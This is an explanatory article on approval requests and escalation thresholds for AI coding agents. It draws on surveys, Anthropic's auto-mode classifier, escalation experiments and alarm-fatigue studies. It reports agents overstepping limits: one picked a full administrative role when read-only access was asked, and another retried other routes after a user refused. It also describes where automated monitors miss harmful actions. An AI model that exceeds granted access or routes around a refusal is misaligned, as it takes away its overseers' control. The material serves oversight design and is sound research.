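*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Careful developers may assume that reading the finished code is enough, but a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code.

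Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Among those who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. Hearing about problems probably didn't make developers careless. Those who had heard of them probably differ in some other way, perhaps because they give agents more kinds of work. But the survey doesn't support the idea that telling people about the dangers is enough to make them read requests closely.

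### Automatic review in place of approval

Anthropic responded by no longer asking users to approve most actions. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans started in "auto mode" unless the user had chosen another setting. In auto mode, a separate language model decides whether an action can go ahead. Routine steps such as reading files or editing code within the project skip this check. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also be the default for most of its Claude apps on the same plans.

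The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. A fast first stage flags anything doubtful, and a slower second stage rechecks those actions. If the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries a safer approach, though it can also ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the user for approval.

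Anthropic tested an earlier version on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the harmful ones. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, about 17% of the blocks would be correct, whereas if the agent asked for approval of every action, only 0.1% of its requests would concern a harmful one. Most blocks would still be false alarms, but the agent can usually respond by trying again without involving the user, so people have fewer false alarms to get used to.

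Whether this makes an agent safer depends on how carefully people would otherwise have reviewed its actions. A check that misses 17% of harmful actions is far better than the testers, who missed 86%, though the two rates come from different cases. Someone who studies every request might do better than the check, and Anthropic calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for such people. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

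Anthropic also used a model to grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen the mode themselves, and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so auto mode would look safer than it was if the safety systems flagged harmless auto-mode sessions more readily.

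Zhong and colleagues propose a different way to ask less often. Their file system, YoloFS, holds all of an agent's changes in a separate area until the user reviews them together and decides whether to keep them. Agents completed 99% of 112 routine tasks, the same rate as without YoloFS, and needed less input from the user. In 11 other tasks, a command did hidden damage to files. The agent noticed and undid the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. A final review can't help if the agent has already sent someone a password, so YoloFS still asks before the agent opens sensitive files.

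## How sensitive an AI agent's escalation threshold should be

Auto mode and YoloFS still leave some decisions to the user, and their designers had to choose which ones. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) gives a simple rule for making this choice by comparing the burden of asking with the expected harm from a mistake.

### The basic rule

Suppose an agent has a probability p of being right about what the person wants. Asking costs c_l, the person's time and effort. Acting alone costs nothing if the agent is right and c_w if it is wrong, which comes to (1 − p) × c_w on average. Asking is cheaper when c_l is less than this, or in other words when

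p < 1 − c_l/c_w.

If an error is four times as bad as asking, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 75% likely to be right. If an error is 50 times as bad, the cutoff rises to 98%. The best alert threshold comes from the same comparison, except that the agent's probability of being right already includes the base rate. Raising this confidence threshold makes the agent ask more often, whereas raising an alert threshold produces fewer alerts.

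An agent can follow the rule and still make the wrong choice about whether to escalate if it misjudges p. If the best threshold is 75%, an agent that overestimates its accuracy by 20 percentage points will act alone whenever it is more than 55% likely to be right.

### How eight language models decide when to ask

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on four kinds of prediction: whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a comment toxic, and which of two films somebody would prefer. For each case, the model received a sentence about how accurate a simple statistical rule was for similar cases. For example, lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model made its prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person.

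The researchers compared cases with different accuracies to estimate the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time, which they call its implicit threshold. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the cost rule in reverse.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Best if an error costs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 times as much as asking |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 times |
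| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 times |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 times |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 times |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | no ratio fits |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | no ratio fits |

The values over 100% come from extending a fitted straight line, and describe models that escalated most cases even when the statistical rule was very accurate. Nobody had told the models how serious an error would be, so a threshold of 53% or 92% isn't wrong in itself. But a developer who replaces GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would get an agent that escalates far less often, without deciding that errors matter less. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold.

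DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated each model's confidence in its own accuracy by leaving out the sentence about accuracy, measuring how often the model escalated, and finding the stated accuracy that had produced the same escalation rate. These implied estimates averaged between 76% and 97%, depending on the model, while actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini's estimates were up to 38 percentage points too low on loans and up to 27 too high on toxic comments. These errors cancelled out, so its average estimate of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78%. The method infers confidence from behaviour, so if a model escalates for some other reason when it has no statistics, that would be measured as low confidence.

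The researchers then tried to move two of the models to the right threshold for when an error is four times as bad as asking. The table shows how often each model made the better choice between acting and escalating.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 62% | 65% |
| Told the cost ratio | 64% | 76% |
| More reasoning | 62% | 73% |
| Both | 79% | 87% |

Fine-tuning worked better still. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of reading the accuracy from the prompt, multiplying the error rate by the cost ratio and comparing the result with the cost of asking. The model then chose correctly almost every time, even on the film task, which was not in its training.

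This success depended on the sentence about accuracy. Without it, the fine-tuned model made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and did the arithmetic correctly with it. At a cost ratio of 4, where the exact figure matters most, it made the right choice only 48% to 68% of the time. A coding agent about to delete a folder doesn't usually have statistics on how often such deletions turn out to be wrong. Training can evidently teach a model to apply the cost rule, but somebody still has to supply a good estimate of p.

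### When the person may miss the error

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju define the right answer as the one the person would prefer, so in their model asking the person always prevents the error. But real users approve many harmful requests. A small change extends the rule to people who miss errors, though this extension is a new calculation, not a result from their paper.

Suppose the person catches a wrong action with probability k and always approves a right one. Acting alone still costs (1 − p) × c_w on average. Asking costs c_l, plus (1 − p) × (1 − k) × c_w for the errors that the person lets through. Subtracting one from the other, asking is cheaper when c_l < k × (1 − p) × c_w, or

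p < 1 − c_l/(k × c_w).

If an error does 50 times as much harm as asking, an agent overseen by a person who catches every error (k = 1) should ask whenever it is less than 98% likely to be right. If the person catches only 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did, the threshold falls to about 85%. The table expresses each threshold as the chance of error above which asking is worthwhile. Its bottom row uses the catch rate for testers who had already answered at least 50 requests.

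| Share of errors the person catches | Error costs 10 times as much as asking | 50 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 13.6% | 74% | 15% | 0.7% |
| 5% | never | 40% | 2% |

The formula also leaves out the harm of refusing good actions. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people with the most effective approval screen refused 14% of harmless requests. If each wrong refusal is as bad as five interruptions, wrong refusals add the equivalent of about 0.7 of an interruption to the average burden of asking about a harmless action.

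Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives a related threshold for a small language model that can hand its work to a larger one. Once the small model can only answer or hand over, it should hand over if its chance of being right is below q − γ/L. Here q is the larger model's chance of being right, γ is the penalty for a handover and L is the penalty for an error. This differs from the rule for approval requests because the larger model's answer replaces the smaller one's, so an unreliable larger model can turn a right answer into a wrong one. An approver who doesn't read the request leaves the agent's action as it was and mostly wastes time. With q at 13.6% and the penalty for an error 50 times that for a handover, Shaikh's threshold would be below 12%, compared with 85% for an approval request.

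A low k is a reason to ask less often, but it doesn't make acting alone any safer. Suppose an action has a 20% chance of being wrong, an error is as bad as 50 interruptions, and a person catches 13.6% of errors. The expected harm and disruption equals 10 interruptions if the agent acts alone and about 9.6 if it asks. A safer route that avoided the risk altogether would be better than either if it were less of a burden than nine interruptions. Anthropic gives an example from its own staff in which an agent that had to set up read-only access to billing data chose a role with full administrative control, and the automatic check blocked it. The agent could choose a narrower role instead, so nobody needed to judge whether the broad one was safe.

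### When attention depends on the threshold

So far k has been fixed, but the number and quality of requests may change how carefully people read them. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, treated an alarm and the person who checks it as a single detection system. They found that the usual practice of setting the alarm for its own best balance of hits and false alarms does not give the best results for the two together, and they recommended taking the person's workload into account.

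The earlier example with 1,000 agent actions shows how much this could matter. Ten of the actions are harmful, and the agent's risk scores separate harmful from harmless ones with a d′ of 2.5. The table gives the share of the ten harmful actions that people would stop under three assumptions about their behaviour:

- People with fixed attention catch 13.6% of harmful requests at every threshold.
- People who match examine a share of requests equal to the PPV, chosen at random, and approve the rest unread.
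- People with limited capacity examine 30 requests and approve any others unread, with harmful requests spread evenly among them.

People who match or have limited capacity always judge correctly when they do examine a request. As before, the numbers are invented for illustration.

| Cut | Requests | PPV | Stopped if people examine everything | Fixed attention | Matching | Capacity of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
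| 1.25 | 114 | 8% | 89% | 12% | 7% | 24% |
| 2.0 | 29 | 23.5% | 69% | 9% | 16% | 69% |
| 2.7 | 8 | 55% | 42% | 6% | 23% | 42% |
| 3.5 | 2 | 87% | 16% | 2% | 14% | 16% |

With fixed attention, the lowest threshold stops the most harm, and the only reason to raise it is to save people's time. With matching, the best threshold is close to 2.7, and an agent that asks 114 times would have fewer harmful actions stopped than one that asks twice. But even at 2.7, more than three quarters of the harmful actions go ahead. A better risk score would help much more than any change of threshold. With a d′ of 3.5 and the same threshold, people who match would stop 55% of the harmful actions.

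The best threshold produces about as many requests as people can examine. A threshold of 1.25 does badly because 84 of the 114 requests go unread. If people could see all 114 together and start with the 30 riskiest, they would again stop about 69%. So a low threshold does less damage when requests can wait to be reviewed together than when the agent needs each answer immediately.

Nobody has shown that users of AI agents behave in either of these last two ways. Few individual students at the simulated chemical plant matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, and people in Yan's experiment refused no larger a share of overreaching requests when those requests were more common. The matching column may therefore overstate how much a higher threshold would improve attention.

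The fall in the testers' catch rate gives another rough estimate of the harm done by an early request. If the rate drops steadily from 17% to 5% over 50 requests, each request lowers it by 0.24 percentage points. If seven harmful requests are still to come, and missing one does 50 times as much harm as an interruption, this loss of attention does as much harm as 0.84 of an interruption. An early request would then do almost twice the harm of the interruption alone. This assumes that the earlier requests caused the whole fall, which Anthropic's trial could not establish.

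### A simulation in which asking less was safer

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Emre Turan simulated a reviewer who gets tired. A language model scored the risk of each of 125 actions by a coding agent, and the simulated reviewer checked every action that scored above a threshold. The reviewer caught every dangerous action until they had checked a certain number of actions, called their capacity. After that, each action they checked lowered their catch rate by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%.

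| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through when escalating everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating every action was always less safe than escalating only some. When Turan left out tiredness and counted a catastrophic miss as 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the best policy by that measure was to escalate almost everything.

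Turan states that the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about real people. The simulated reviewer starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands from the start. The simulated reviewer also never recovers, though a real one could take a break. The catch rate depends only on the number of requests, so true alerts wear the reviewer out as fast as false ones, which means the simulation models tiredness rather than a cry-wolf effect.

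Turan labelled all 125 actions alone, and the three reviewers whose labels agreed only moderately were a language model playing three roles. Turan also deliberately included many hard cases, and by Turan's labels, 83 of the actions needed approval or should have been blocked. In ordinary use, nearly all actions are harmless, so an agent could presumably leave out a far larger share than the 28% to 36% that was best here. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to where to set a real agent's threshold.

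### What happened when a hospital raised its threshold

Doctors at a Baltimore hospital overrode nearly all of its computer system's warnings about drugs that might interact badly. In January 2014, the hospital tried to remedy this by switching off warnings about interactions of intermediate severity and keeping those about severe ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before and after the change.

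The share of drug orders that triggered a warning fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, and the share of those orders that staff then cancelled rose from 5.3% to 7.4%. The total number of cancelled orders still fell, from about 3,300 to about 2,900, because there were so many fewer warnings.

If fewer warnings had made staff more attentive in general, they should have accepted more of the warnings that the hospital left unchanged. Among orders with a single warning, staff accepted 7.7% of duplicate-drug warnings both before and after the reduction, while acceptance of allergy warnings fell from 21.4% to 17.9%. Acceptance of interaction warnings rose from 2.1% to 3.9%, but the remaining ones were all severe, so staff may have had better reasons to act on them.

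The hospital did not measure how many patients were harmed, and a doctor who overrides a warning may still watch the patient more closely. Five months may also be too short to undo habits built up over years. But the hospital's experience is a reason not to expect that cutting an agent's requests by a third will make people read the rest.

### Reasons to ask more often

If an error could be irreversible, it may do so much harm that even an inattentive person is worth asking. Suppose losing a company's only copy of its customer records is 10,000 times as bad as an interruption. The agent should then ask a person who catches 13.6% of errors whenever the chance of error is above 0.07%. People may also give such requests more attention, as developers in the survey by Salerno and colleagues said they did with deletions.

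Making alerts quicker to check helps because it lowers c_l and also raises k, since people are more likely to make a check that takes five seconds than one that takes a minute. The students at the chemical plant checked even alarms that were unlikely to be true when they had a quick, reliable way to do so. An agent can offer a quick check by showing someone the three files a command would delete, rather than asking them to approve a script they would have to open and read.

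Waiting can also make an error harder to fix. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied handovers from an AI agent to human workers on Taobao, a shopping site owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. In August 2024 the company randomly assigned 302 of 647 customer-service workers to supervise an agent that handled routine chats, while the other workers handled all their chats themselves.

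A monitoring program handed a chat to the worker if the problem was too hard for the agent or if the customer seemed frustrated. Workers could also step in on their own. The table compares each kind of chat with similar ones that people handled from start to finish.

| Reason for the handover | Chats | Length of chat | Customers who came back with the same problem | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
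| Problem beyond the agent | 4,879 | 19% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Frustrated customer | 954 | 41% longer | 6 points more | 0.93 lower |
| Worker stepped in | 1,362 | 9.5% longer | 3 points fewer (weak evidence) | 0.52 lower |
| No handover | 3,874 | 65% shorter | No clear change | 0.86 lower |

Handovers prompted by frustration tended to come much later in the chat than the other two kinds. After a late handover, workers replied more slowly, wrote fewer messages and did less to find a solution. Wang and colleagues conclude that early intervention matters because workers put in less effort once a chat seems too late to fix.

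The ratings only weakly support this, because customers gave almost equally low ratings to chats that the agent finished without a handover. Repeat contacts are better evidence, since they rose only after the late handovers. But the company randomized workers, not kinds of handover, so Wang and colleagues compared chats matched on 12 characteristics of the chat, the customer and the worker. Even with this matching, customers who became frustrated with the agent might have been hard to satisfy anyway, and workers who stepped in early may have picked the chats they could still save.

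In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed a piece of information from an agent's instructions and supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the steps the task normally took. On one set of tasks, agents that never learned a missing detail about the goal succeeded at least once in three attempts 40% of the time. Supplying the detail after 10% of the steps raised this to 78%, almost as high as including it from the start. Supplying it after 30% of the steps raised the rate to 50%, and after 70% it no longer helped. Details about which data to use still helped somewhat when supplied up to about halfway through the task.

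Some of these results rest on only a few tasks. The agents also received the information automatically, so the experiment doesn't account for the disruption of interrupting someone. When Gulati and colleagues let three models decide for themselves when to ask, one never did. The other two asked their first question 43% and 50% of the way through on average, too late for most questions about the goal.

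An agent that asks questions based only on the risk of its next step will miss a misunderstanding about the goal. For example, each step towards writing the wrong report can be harmless, so none triggers a question until the work is nearly finished. An agent should therefore ask about the goal at the start more readily than it asks about individual steps later. Questions about the goal may also be more useful to the user, since people reject Claude Code's plans far more often than its individual commands.

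### Setting the threshold in practice

The cost rule gives a separate threshold for each level of severity, because a threshold that suits a mistake the user can undo in a minute doesn't suit one that nobody can undo. An agent could act without asking where the user can easily restore the previous state, ask about actions that could do more harm only when the risk is substantial, and ask about irreversible ones even when the risk is small. These levels depend on how bad the trouble would be, whereas the levels of a likelihood alarm show how probable it is.

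Designers can calculate the costs instead of guessing them. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) describes a content-moderation system that sends a language model's doubtful decisions to human reviewers. Its designers calculated the cost of review from review time and reviewers' hourly pay, then chose the threshold with the lowest cost on a separate set of test cases. They assumed that reviewers would catch every error passed to them, so a designer whose reviewers miss some should include k.

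The most serious alerts have to stay rare to keep their meaning. When hardly anyone should take an action, blocking it avoids relying on someone to pay attention to a warning. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* describes a hospital that sorted its drug-interaction warnings by severity. The most serious made up only 0.2% of the total, and doctors could not go ahead with those orders. Similarly, Anthropic designed auto mode never to approve sending code or passwords to outsiders, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

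Sorting actions by severity also produces errors. Yan tested a language model that sorted software tools by what they could do, such as spending money or deleting things. When Yan simulated a rule forbidding one kind of action, the model failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped and stopped 4% of those it should have allowed.

Each request should also contain the evidence a person needs to judge it. In Hossain and colleagues' study, people caught 76% of harmful requests with a detailed screen organized by consequence and 45% with a short description, but the detailed screen took twice as long. These results can be used to estimate when the extra time is worthwhile. Suppose an action's expected harm is its chance of being wrong times the harm the error would do, measured in seconds of the person's time. If we ignore wrong refusals, not asking is best below about 36 seconds, the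 short description is best from there to about 55, and the detailed screen is best above that. When an error could take hours to repair, even a 1% risk usually justifies the detailed screen.

Salerno and colleagues suggest that requests should also show whether the user could undo the action. The evidence should come from a record of what the agent did, not from the agent's own account. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that keeps such a record. In a test without human reviewers, it detected 89% of 120 violations, but it would not have alerted a reviewer to the other 11%.

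Limiting the number of requests protects the person's attention, provided the agent doesn't go ahead without approval once it reaches the limit. It could hold the remaining actions for a joint review, look for a safer route or stop work. A refusal should also apply to other ways of doing the same thing, or the user may have to make the same decision repeatedly. One developer whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed refused several requests, only for the agent to try another way.

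Letting users set the threshold is unlikely to be enough. Meyer and Sheridan (2017), in *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds*, argue that people often can't find the best setting, partly because they react strongly to false alarms and partly because the information they need is hard to collect. A user notices every needless request, but may take weeks to discover that the agent deleted the wrong file.

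Designers need to measure both the share of an agent's requests that are harmful (the PPV) and the share of those harmful requests that people catch. The refusal rate can't replace either measure, because it can be low for two reasons that need different remedies. If few requests are harmful and people catch them, the designer can consider raising the alert threshold. If many are harmful and people miss most of them, the designer needs to improve how people review requests.

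To tell these cases apart, someone has to examine a sample of requests carefully without knowing how users answered them. The designer can also insert occasional test requests that look dangerous but do nothing if the user approves them, much as Anthropic did in its trial. One user would see too few of these to give a reliable figure, so the designer would have to pool results across many users.

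Finding the harmful actions that the agent never asked about is harder. In the example with a threshold of 2.0, the agent takes 971 actions without asking, and three of them are harmful. A random sample of 100 of these actions would include none of the harmful ones about 73% of the time. Reviewers would find more by looking at the actions whose risk scores fell just below the threshold.
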